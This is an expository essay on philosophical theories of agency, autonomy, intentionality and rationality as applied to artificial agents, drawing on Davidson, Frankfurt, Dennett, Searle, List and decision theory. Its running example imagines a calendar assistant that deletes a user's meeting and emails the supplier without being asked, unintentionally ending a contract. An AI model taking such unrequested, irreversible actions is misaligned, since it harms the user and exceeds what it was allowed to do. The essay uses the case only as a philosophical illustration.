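# Agency and autonomy in artificial agents

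## What counts as acting, and what counts as being autonomous

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts by defining an agent, roughly, as a being that can act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. This leaves open what acting requires, which philosophers disagree about. For a long time they argued mainly about people, and less often about animals and organisations. Now they argue about software too, because engineers describe many AI systems as autonomous agents.

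A user tells an AI assistant that she needs Thursday afternoon free to finish a report. The assistant finds a three o'clock meeting with a supplier in her calendar, deletes it and emails the supplier an apology. In one sense the assistant clearly cancelled the meeting, since the meeting is off and the user never touched the calendar. But the mail server also played a part, and nobody thinks it cancelled anything. Perhaps the user cancelled the meeting herself and the assistant was only the means, like a pen she uses to sign a letter. In that case the cancellation happened through the assistant but was not something the assistant did.

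### Raising an arm

The general version of this puzzle, which philosophers call the problem of action, is what separates something an agent does from something that merely happens to her. In the standard example, a woman raises her arm to greet a friend. A minute later, someone grabs her wrist and pushes the arm up along the same path. She raised her arm only the first time. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if one subtracts the arm's going up from the raising of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, many philosophers have taken him to be asking for an extra ingredient that the first event has and the second lacks.

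Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, suggests a counterpart for machines in the difference between an output produced through a process of learning and one caused by a glitch in a circuit. If a synchronisation error wipes the three o'clock entry while the assistant is idle, the assistant plainly did not do that. Wong adds that being able to draw this distinction does not show that the system is active, in any substantial way, when its output comes from learning. That seems right, since a washing machine can malfunction too, and few people conclude from this that it acts when it works.

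The standard answer to the problem goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Both explain action through intentional action, which they tie to acting for a reason. Only Davidson holds that the reason causes the action. For him, a reason is a desire (or some other favourable attitude) paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes Gus will give him one, but he also wants a cream soda and believes Gus sells them. Either pair would make sense of the trip. If he went for the haircut and not for the soda, Davidson's explanation is that the desire for a haircut and its matching belief caused the trip. On this view, an event is an action if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Many later causal theorists, following Michael Bratman,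 give the main role to intentions, because someone can want clean teeth and know where the dentist is for years without going.

An event can be intentional under one description and not under another. Someone flips a switch, lights the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, she performed one action, and she did alert the burglar, though not intentionally. The same would apply to the assistant if it is an agent. If the Thursday meeting was the supplier's last chance to renew a contract, then by deleting the meeting the assistant unintentionally ended the contract.

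Anscombe's account is a rival to the causal one. She holds that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her example, a man is moving his arms up and down to work a pump, and he is working the pump to send poisoned water into a house whose inhabitants he wants dead. If he is asked why he is doing one of these things and answers "I was not aware I was doing that", he was not doing it intentionally under that description. He also knows what he is doing without observing himself, whereas a neighbour would have to look. An AI assistant will answer "Why did you cancel my meeting?" fluently. But if it pieces the answer together afterwards from a log of events, its knowledge is more like the neighbour's than the man's, so its fluency is weak evidence that it meets Anscombe's condition.

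### Causes that go astray, and Frankfurt's alternative

The causal theory depends heavily on the phrase "in the right way", as Davidson knew. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have given him a reason for it, yet he did not let go intentionally. Arguably he did not act at all, since his grip failed. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right kind of causation, and treated his theory as giving only necessary conditions for agency.

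One family of proposed repairs requires an agent's behaviour to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who was letting go intentionally would have moved his fingers differently on a stickier rope, and would have changed his behaviour if he had noticed a safety latch at his hip. The unnerved climber would have done neither. There is still no agreed solution.

Harry Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978), which Di Nucci quotes at length in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), argues that causal theorists are wrong to focus on what comes before a movement. For Frankfurt, action depends on whether the person guides the movement while it is happening. Guidance need not involve visible effort. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car still moves under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. The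 climber does not have this kind of control over his hands.

This gives us something fairly practical to look for in the assistant, such as whether it notices a calendar error and tries again, or whether it stops before sending the apology if the user writes halfway through that the supplier has moved to Friday. A program that issues one delete command and never checks the result has nothing like guidance, even if both programs would leave the calendar in the same state on an ordinary Thursday.

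Explaining action as guided movement also has problems. Pupils narrow in bright light and keep adjusting as the light changes, but people do not narrow their pupils in the way they raise their arms. Frankfurt therefore distinguished movements guided by the agent from movements guided by some mechanism inside her, but that distinction requires some prior idea of which mechanisms count as the agent. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) gives another difficult case, in which a physiotherapist loosely grips a patient's arm and moves it up and down. The patient could stop the movement at any moment, so she seems to have the required control, yet the physiotherapist is moving the arm. Being able to intervene is probably part of acting, but it is hard to see how it could be all of it.

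Frankfurt also had an argument about spiders, which the lecture notes *Mind and Reality* summarize as follows. There is a difference between what a spider does and what merely happens to it, and the same difference exists in human lives. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the difference in their case, and therefore cannot explain it in ours. The questionable premise is that the difference is the same in both cases. Someone could hold that people, at least sometimes, act in a more demanding sense than spiders do, and that a theory like Davidson's describes only that kind of action.

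### Minimal, intentional and rational agency

The spider also raises the question of whether a system can act at all, which Wong calls the problem of agenthood. He separates this from the problem of action, which is whether a particular stretch of behaviour is something the system did. Philosophers of action mostly skipped the problem of agenthood because they wrote about healthy adult humans, who obviously can act. Nobody can take that for granted with infants, insects or software. Looking as if it is acting is only weak evidence that a system can act, since Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that people attribute agency even to moving two-dimensional shapes.

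At a May 2026 symposium held by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed dividing the question into three levels. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports his proposal.

Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and the ability to adapt to it, but not beliefs or reflection. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is a reasonable example. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, who introduced a notion of minimal agency in 2009, also count bacteria as agents, but they require in addition that the system maintain itself through metabolism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, artificial systems therefore lack even minimal agency on their version. Without the metabolism requirement, machines could qualify.

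Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. The agent represents the world as being some way and acts to get what it prefers. A dog that goes to the kitchen cupboard because it wants a biscuit and believes the biscuits are there would be an intentional agent. Davidson thought that having beliefs requires language, which excludes the dog. On Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour well enough, and the dog meets that standard, as do many other systems.

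A rational agent can also assess its own beliefs and desires and revise them in response to reasons. Adult humans are the usual example. A woman who wants to accept a job abroad might ask herself whether she wants it only because her brother has one like it, conclude that she does, and stop wanting it. Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard here than people, whose own desires come from biology and upbringing.

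He advised asking which capacities bear on the question at hand, rather than whether AI systems are "really" agents. Intentional and rational agency are more closely linked to moral status and responsibility than minimal agency is. This distinction clarifies the case of the user with the cancelled meeting. An assistant could show goal-directed, adaptive behaviour, and so act in the minimal sense, without having any beliefs about her Thursday. Some researchers go beyond three levels and score systems on several separate dimensions to produce an agency profile.

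### Three meanings of "autonomous"

"Autonomous" causes at least as much confusion as "agent", because three groups of people use the word for different things:

- Independence, the engineer's sense: the system operates without human intervention.
- Self-government, the moral philosopher's sense: the agent acts on ends or principles that are its own.
- Self-maintenance, the theoretical biologist's sense: the system produces and sustains itself through its own activity.

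A system can easily be autonomous in one of these senses and not in another. A bacterium maintains itself but doesn't govern itself by principles. The assistant may work independently, running all night without supervision, but on a goal that the user typed in. Philosophers have long argued over what self-government requires. For Bratman, the agent must act from a standpoint that is truly his own. Some people treat a requirement of this sort as part of agency itself. At the IVADO symposium, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, held that agency involves pursuing one's own ends, and that AI agents fall short because other people assign them their goals. Someone who means only minimal agency can accept every fact he cites about AI systems and still call them agents.

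### What engineers mean by an agent

Engineers ask for far less. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's classic textbook, defines AI, in a passage that Wong quotes, as "the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". A percept is whatever the system's sensors deliver at a moment. Each agent implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions:

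*f* : *P*\* → *A*

Here *P* is the set of possible percepts, *P*\* is the set of all finite sequences of them, and *A* is the set of available actions. For a thermostat, *P* might contain "below 20 degrees" and "20 degrees or above", and *A* might contain "heating on" and "heating off". The thermostat's function depends only on the latest percept. A chess program also fits the definition, with positions as percepts and moves as actions, and so does a doorbell if the definition is read literally.

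The definition does not include beliefs, desires or goals. Russell and Norvig introduce goals later, when they define a rational agent as one that selects the action it can expect to do best on some measure of performance. The definition also doesn't explain what an action is, so any output counts as one, and Wong complains that the book never defends its premise that artificial systems are agents. The definition is fine for organising a textbook, but it cannot answer the question about the meeting.

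The function *f* assigns an action to every possible history of percepts, including those in which the deletion failed. It therefore captures part of Frankfurt's guidance. It does not capture Davidson's condition, because a program that works through a plan could have the same *f* as a gigantic table that lists a response for every input, even though the causes of their outputs differed completely.

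A policy is the rule a system uses to select an action given what it has observed, so it is close to *f*. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards, which are numbers that score the results. The training procedure then adjusts the policy so that behaviour that earns more reward over time becomes more likely. A language model is a program that predicts the next word or piece of a word from the text so far, and it writes by repeating this prediction. Developers usually train the models behind chat assistants further, partly by reinforcement learning on human feedback.

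A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that gives it memory, tools and a repeated cycle of acting and observing. The assistant in the example is one. The program puts the user's request into the model's input, together with a description of the available calendar commands. The model writes a command to list Thursday's events, and the program runs it and adds the result to the input. The model then writes a command to delete the three o'clock entry. The cycle continues until the model writes that the task is finished.

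The model may have cancelled the meeting even though it produced only text and never touched the calendar. Davidson held that people never do more than move their bodies, and that the rest is up to nature, but he still counted lighting a room among the things they do. Similarly, if writing the delete command was an action, so was cancelling the meeting. It is harder to say whether writing the command was an action and, if it was, whether the model or the whole program around it performed it.

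## Purposeful machines and the intentional stance, from 1943

The assistant that deletes a meeting appears to be pursuing a goal, and so do much simpler machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow (1943) argued that some machines have purposes in the same sense as animals do. They wanted a definition that an observer could apply from outside, by comparing an object's inputs and outputs and ignoring its construction. The idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that this device had to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell arrived. The 1943 paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

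### Purpose as negative feedback

Under the 1943 definition, behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Many machines don't meet this definition. A clock, for example, is designed for a purpose, but its movement isn't directed at any particular final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it can also fire at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because pursuing a goal is part of how it works.

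The torpedo has negative feedback, which means the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next. A thermostat set to 20 degrees works the same way. At 18 degrees the gap is two degrees and the heating comes on, and at 20 it goes off. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer, although the thermostat has no instructions about windows. A heater on a timer might keep the same room at 20 degrees for most of the winter, but it would not run for longer if someone opened the window.

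Suppose the torpedo is pointing 8 degrees to one side of a ship. Every second it measures its error *e* and turns back by some multiple *k* of that error, which leaves a new error of

*e*′ = (1 − *k*)*e*

With *k* = 0.5 the error goes 8, 4, 2, 1, and the torpedo homes in. If the ship turns, the next measurement reflects the change. With *k* = 2.5 the error goes 8, −12, 18, −27, so the torpedo swings more and more widely from side to side and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this kind of failure and compare it with what happens to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further and further as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. They suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control this sort of feedback. Their account of purpose thus produced a hypothesis that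 physiologists could investigate, which most definitions of purpose have not done.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) ranks purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, and someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

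The scheme is slightly inconsistent. The paper states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also includes a category of purposeful behaviour without feedback, for cases like a snake's strike, which is too fast to correct once it has started. Still, a homing torpedo clearly has something like the guidance that Frankfurt thought essential to action, and it is at least a candidate for minimal agency.

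### Taylor's objection

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that these definitions are far too broad. The 1943 paper counts any change of a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so, he pointed out, a static object is behaving if other objects move around it. The word "correlation" doesn't narrow the definitions much either, since two things are ordinarily correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and everything stands in some relationship to something.

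Even negative feedback, which looks like a stricter requirement, occurs in things that nobody thinks have goals, at least as Taylor paraphrases it. He describes it as an object's effects acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. A candle in a sealed jar fits that description because its flame uses up oxygen, which weakens the flame until it goes out. Taylor also doubted that an observer could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that misses ends up on the seabed, and so do the pieces of one that hits. We say that its goal was the ship and not the seabed partly because we know that navies use torpedoes to sink ships.

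Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. In a part of their reply quoted in *The Things We Do*, they describe a car pursuing a man. If the car turns whenever he turns, the chase looks equally purposeful whether a human or a mechanism is steering. This seems right about the car, and it is a good reason not to require a human driver, but it doesn't help with the candle example.

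A natural repair is to require that a system reach its goal from many starting points. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* uses this requirement to exclude a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it. But a marble in a bowl meets the requirement, since it rolls to the bottom from any starting point. The paper also requires that the system choose its direction, or appear to, which might exclude the marble. However, the account then relies on choice, which feedback was supposed to explain.

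The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed the opposite problem in 1959. A cat may crouch at a mousehole when there is no mouse inside. The cat has a purpose, but no signals from a mouse are steering it. The obvious explanation is that the cat believes there is a mouse in the hole, but the 1943 account has no place for beliefs.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett allowed talk of a machine's beliefs but still refused to look for them inside the machine. He asked what someone has to assume to predict a system, and his usual example was a chess-playing computer. He called the three main sets of assumptions "stances".

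Suppose the program is playing Black, White has just attacked the black queen, and the queen has only one safe square to go to.

A predictor using the physical stance would work out the computer's next move from the electrical state of every component and the laws of physics. Nobody does this, because there are too many variables. People do use the physical stance when something breaks, for instance to predict that the computer will not reply because it isn't plugged in.

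From the design stance, the predictor reads the program. Suppose it lists the legal moves, looks four moves ahead, adds up the value of the pieces left on the board and picks the move with the best result against White's best replies. She can follow these steps herself and find the program's move without knowing anything about the chips, provided the computer works as designed.

An observer who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer ignores its program as well as its hardware. She asks what it knows (the position and the rules), what it wants (to win), and what a rational player with those beliefs and desires would do. If its queen is under attack and has one safe square, such a player would save the queen, so she predicts that the queen will move there. The prediction takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of programming.

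Predictions that take less work depend on more assumptions. Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a chess program assumes that it works and also that it plays sensibly. If moving the queen to the "safe" square allows a forced checkmate six moves later, a program that looks only four moves ahead will make the move anyway. This mistake is predictable from the design stance, but from the intentional stance only if the predictor happens to know how far ahead the program looks.

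Dennett claims that passing this kind of test is all there is to having beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes Dennett's later formulation, in which a system is intentional by definition if taking the intentional stance towards it makes it "usefully and voluminously predictable". *The Intentional Stance*, a Lancaster University teaching page, notes that good chess computers qualify.

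The requirement that the intentional stance predict behaviour "usefully and voluminously" excludes trivial cases. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett considers attributing to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone could already predict that. Taylor's candle fails for the same reason. The beliefs and desires must also be worked out from the system's situation, not from what it has just done, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

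A thermostat only just qualifies for the intentional stance. Treating it as wanting 20 degrees and believing that the room is colder predicts that it will turn on the heating. But it has only a handful of "beliefs", and hardly anything makes them beliefs about rooms. If an engineer wires the same switch to a float in a water tank, the state that meant "too cold" now means "too empty". Dennett argued that a richer connection to the world rules out more of these alternative interpretations. A thermostat that could also see the occupants shivering and order more fuel would be much harder to reinterpret as a water gauge. Dennett therefore saw no sharp line between thermostats and people, just a difference in how much behaviour the stance predicts.

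### Patterns that are really there

Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) is his main attempt to explain why beliefs don't exist only in the observer's mind, even though the intentional stance can easily sound as if they do.

He asks the reader to imagine pictures made of 900 dots, in which black and white squares alternate like a bar code, with varying amounts of random error. Listing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, a bit being one yes-or-no answer. It may be shorter to say "bar code, except for these dots" and list the exceptions. A standard formula from information theory gives the average number of bits needed for the exceptions if each dot has probability *p* of being wrong:

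900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

This comes to about 422 bits if errors affect a tenth of the dots, and about 730, still a saving, if they affect a quarter. If they affect half, it comes to 900, and the bar code has disappeared. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found it. Beliefs and desires are real in this sense because they give us a short, somewhat inaccurate description of what would otherwise be an enormous amount of physical detail.

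His other example is the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell is on if exactly three of its neighbours were on, unchanged if exactly two were, and off otherwise. Small groups of cells called gliders move across the grid, and in principle someone could arrange gliders and other shapes into a computer that plays chess. The observer would then know the complete physics of this world, since it is one rule, but she could still predict the next chess move far more quickly by asking what a good player would do. So the intentional stance is useful even when we know exactly how a system works.

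Dennett also accepted that two people might attribute different beliefs and desires to the same system, make different errors, and predict its behavior equally well overall. He thought both would have found real patterns and that there need be no further fact about which description was correct, a consequence of his view that many philosophers dislike. I expect most people would find this easier to accept about a chess program than about themselves, but on Dennett's view it applies to both.

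### Block's machine

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) describes a machine that behaves intelligently without thinking. Its programmers write and store every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. The judge gets a sensible answer whether she asks about her divorce or about prime numbers, but the machine only looks up stored lines. Block concluded that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

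Ned Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the kind of processing that produces it. This is a direct problem for Dennett, because someone taking the intentional stance could predict as much about what Block's lookup-table machine would say as about what a person would say in the same conversation.

Dennett replied that nobody could build a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation. If the judge has only ten sensible options at each of a hundred turns, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible conversations, while the observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A machine that fits in a room and converses well must instead generate its replies by keeping track of what the judge said and working out what follows. Good performance over a wide enough range is therefore strong evidence of sophisticated internal processing.

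I think this is correct about any machine we are likely to meet. But Block knew that his machine was physically impossible, and he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If being predictable in the right way makes something a believer "by definition", a counterexample only has to be imaginable to count against the definition. Dennett can say that the machine would be an intentional system, which is hard to believe, or that prediction is only a very good test for belief. The second answer is more plausible, but it means that predictability no longer defines belief.

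### Searle's distinction

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle objected that a computer's states get their meaning from people. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality", which has no special connection with intending to do things. A woman's thought that it is raining has original intentionality, because it is about the rain whether or not anyone interprets it. If she writes "raining" in her diary, the ink has derived intentionality, because it is about the rain only through people's use of those marks. According to Searle, everything in a computer has only derived intentionality. A number in the chess program's memory stands for a queen because programmers and players treat it as standing for a queen.

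If this is right, the program doesn't want to save its queen. It also can't act for a reason in Davidson's sense, because it has no beliefs or desires of its own to serve as the reason. Wong points out that some kind of artificial agency is still possible, because agency that depends on human agency may still be agency, and some primitive actions may not require reasons.

Dennett attacked the distinction itself in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). He starts with an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. The owner ships it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight puts it into the same state. The state could still mean "quarter", in which case the machine is now making mistakes, or it could mean the Panamanian coin. Dennett says that this depends on what people use the machine for and that there is nothing deeper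 to find out, and Searle could agree with all of this.

Dennett's next, more controversial step is a thought experiment. Someone who wants to survive into the twenty-fifth century in a freezing capsule builds a robot to carry the capsule around, find energy and avoid danger. She can't foresee what the robot will face, so it has to form its own plans, which may eventually conflict with what she wanted. By Searle's standard, its goals are still derived from hers. But Dennett, borrowing from Richard Dawkins, says that our bodies are likewise survival machines for our genes, so if the robot's goals aren't real because they are derived, ours aren't real either.

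The usual response is that natural selection has no intentions for our intentions to derive from, which is a fair point about the word "derived". But Dennett's argument still seems to me to work well against the idea that being designed by someone rules out having real goals. It is weaker against Searle's other claim, that brains have causal powers that produce original intentionality and that running a program doesn't supply them. Dennett denies that this extra ingredient exists, and it's unclear what observation of behaviour could settle who is right.

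### List's realist revision

In a 2025 *Synthese* paper mainly about free will, Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, keeps Dennett's test but proposes that success with the intentional stance is evidence that a system is an agent, not what makes it one. He compares this to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't itself the ability to drive. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because assuming it explains so much, but gravity doesn't consist in the success of their explanations.

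Block's example is a much weaker objection if predictability is evidence of intentional agency, because evidence can be misleading. Talking to the machine for an hour gives someone good reason to think that it is an intentional agent, but opening it and finding an enormous table gives them a better reason to think that it isn't.

The revision also faces the familiar complaint that talk of agents may be a handy shortcut but there is "really" only an algorithm. List replies that one system can have several correct descriptions at different levels. For some medical purposes, it is right to describe a human body as a biophysical system in which neurons fire, but that doesn't mean nobody votes for a party because they prefer its policies. A computer is likewise a physical system with current flowing through microchips, but software engineers couldn't do their jobs if they described it only that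 way. So a correct algorithmic description of an AI system doesn't show that a description in terms of goals is false.

List adds a reason to think that the higher level explains some things that the lower level does not. Suppose a committee member raises his arm to vote "yes". He would not have raised it without the intention to vote "yes", but he would still have raised it if he had that intention and a slightly different pattern of neural activity. So the intention explains the vote better than the exact state of his brain does. The same could hold for a machine if its behaviour varied systematically with its goals and representations and not with lower-level details.

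The argument shows that an algorithm and an agent can be the same thing under two descriptions, but this is not enough to identify an agent, since even a thermostat can be described at more than one level. List therefore calls something a choice-making agent only if treating it as one explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. A thermostat fails this test because its behaviour is easy to explain mechanically. List thinks a simple chess computer fails too, because it can be described as a rule that takes each position to the next one, without mentioning choice.

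Dennett would have good grounds to resist this last step. The rule that takes each position to the next is "make the move that scores highest", which is hard to state manageably without mentioning the scores. List concedes in a footnote that someone might argue this. List's standard is also somewhat awkward for a realist. He allows that a system may warrant an agential description because it is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible. But feasibility depends on who is explaining, and a better engineer shouldn't be able to turn an agent into a non-agent by understanding it. List's best answer is probably his own distinction between evidence and definition, on which the engineer's discovery changes what we have reason to believe about the system without changing the system itself.

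### When nobody can look inside

These differences matter most when the inner workings are unknown. If the company that makes the calendar assistant won't reveal how the assistant works, people must judge it by its behaviour. Wong compares them to field biologists meeting a new species, and contrasts them with physiologists, who study the mechanisms.

The user can apply the 1943 definition without looking inside the assistant. They can put the supplier meeting back and see whether the assistant deletes it again, or move it to Friday and see whether the assistant leaves it alone. If its behaviour keeps reducing the difference between the calendar and a free Thursday afternoon, it has a purpose by this definition. Dennett would want a wider range of tests, such as whether treating the assistant as wanting to free the afternoon also predicts that it will refuse a new invitation for four o'clock,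 or ask before it cancels a medical appointment. If predictions like these keep coming true, the assistant is an intentional system in his view, and the company's files could improve the predictions but couldn't show that it had no beliefs.

Block would wait for the files, because he thinks the kind of processing matters. He could grant that the assistant is too small to contain a table of every possible exchange, but that leaves open many other kinds of processing. Searle would only need to learn that the assistant is just a computer running a program, since he holds that no program produces original intentionality by itself.

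List would treat the assistant as a probable agent if doing so explained its behaviour much better than the alternatives did, but he would remain open to correction. An engineer might later find that the assistant deletes every meeting with an outside address whenever a message contains the words "need" and "free", and that this rule accounts for nearly everything it had done. In that case, the user's belief that it was trying to clear her afternoon was reasonable but wrong. If the engineer instead found internal states that track her commitments and change what the assistant does, that would support her view. The same questions arise for language models, with much more evidence on both sides.

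## Rationality and intelligence as measures of an agent, from 1944

Predictions from the intentional stance depend on what counts as rational, which Dennett left fairly loose. Economists already had a precise definition from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In their definition, a rational agent has preferences consistent enough to be expressed as numbers and picks the option with the highest number on average.

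### Expected utility

Suppose the calendar assistant can either cancel Thursday's supplier meeting or ask the supplier to move it to Friday. Cancelling frees the user's afternoon but annoys the supplier. If the assistant asks and the supplier agrees, the user gets both her free afternoon and her meeting, which is the best outcome. If he refuses, the meeting stays on Thursday, which is the worst outcome.

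Give the best outcome a utility of 10 and the worst a utility of 0. To find the utility of cancelling, look for a gamble between best and worst that the agent ranks level with it. If cancelling is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, its utility is 6. Now suppose the supplier agrees to such requests 70% of the time. Asking him is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

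so the assistant should ask. If he agreed only half the time, asking would be worth 5 and the assistant should cancel. In general, the expected utility of a lottery *L*, which is a list of outcomes *o*ᵢ with probabilities *p*ᵢ, is

EU(*L*) = Σ *p*ᵢ *u*(*o*ᵢ)

where *u* gives the utility of each outcome.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences can be represented in this way if and only if they satisfy certain axioms. The usual modern list has four:

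- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A (and otherwise C) to a 30% chance of B (and otherwise C), and the same for any other C and any other probability above zero.

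By the theorem, such an agent chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility. It need not calculate expected utilities, and the theorem does not restrict what it values.

People often violate these axioms. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both choices, because the first implies that 0.11 *u*($1m) is greater than 0.10 *u*($5m) + 0.01 *u*($0), and the second implies the reverse. The standard explanation is that people violate independence, but *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the philosopher Isaac Levi offered another reading, in which the chooser can't compare some of the options,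 so completeness fails and independence holds. A pattern of choices can therefore show that some axiom is violated without showing which one.

### Money pumps

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is that people who don't can lose money and get nothing in return. According to Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, this argument first appeared in work by Donald Davidson and J. C. C. McKinsey in the 1950s, so Davidson contributed to the theory of rational choice before he wrote about action.

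Eva prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Kyoto, Kyoto to Lima, and Lima to Rome. She has a ticket to Rome. A travel agent offers to exchange it for a ticket to Lima for a £10 fee, and she accepts because she prefers Lima. He then offers Kyoto for another £10, and then Rome for another £10. Eva accepts both times and ends up with the ticket she started with, £30 poorer.

This works only if Eva doesn't look ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that after accepting Kyoto she would pay to swap it for Rome. She prefers Lima to Rome, so she stops at Lima, having paid £10 for a ticket she did want more. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore requires the argument to show that otherwise rational agents would pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew beforehand what decisions they would face.

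### When the best choice comes too late

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon objected in "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955) that expected utility theory leaves out the time and effort needed to work out what to do. Real agents have limited information and limited time to calculate, so he proposed that they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. A man selling his house might decide that £300,000 is acceptable and sell to the first person who offers that much, without estimating the probability of every offer he might get next year. If several people offer more in the first week, he can raise his price. Simon's general term for this was bounded rationality.

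A system that settles for good enough could settle for very little, though, and Simon's account doesn't say which shortcuts are the right ones. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) gives a stricter standard. A system is bounded optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run:

*l*\* = argmax over *l* in *L*(*M*) of *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

*M* is the machine, *L*(*M*) is the set of programs it can run, and *V* is the expected utility the machine obtains in environment *E* when it runs program *l*. The "argmax" gives the program that makes *V* largest.

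Suppose a machine reads addresses on a conveyor belt and has one second to direct each letter to a chute. A quick program needs 0.2 seconds and is right 90% of the time. A more careful one needs 0.8 seconds and is right 97% of the time. A third considers every address the handwriting could represent and makes the perfectly rational choice, the chute with the highest expected utility. It is right 99.9% of the time, but it needs three seconds, so every letter falls into the reject bin before it finishes. On this machine the careful program is bounded optimal. On a computer four times as fast, the third program would finish in 0.75 seconds and become the best one.

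Calculating how long to calculate also takes time, so a system that tries it faces a regress. Russell and Subramanian avoid this by judging the whole program instead of each decision. The best program may be one that never calculates when to stop. They also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which a program meets if running it on a machine faster by some fixed factor would let it do as well as the best program on hard enough problems.

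They suggested that AI could usefully be characterised as the study of bounded optimality, though they said this claim "may, or may not, stand the test of time". Taken literally, it hasn't, since the companies that build language models don't prove that their programs are the best their hardware could run. But the idea still matters when rationality is used as a test of agency. If removing the last few inconsistencies from a system's choices would make it too slow, the best program for its machine will have inconsistent preferences. An occasional preference cycle is therefore weak evidence that a system isn't an agent.

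### Intelligence as a score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns performance into a single number meant to apply to any machine. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in *E*

Here π is the agent, represented by its policy. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

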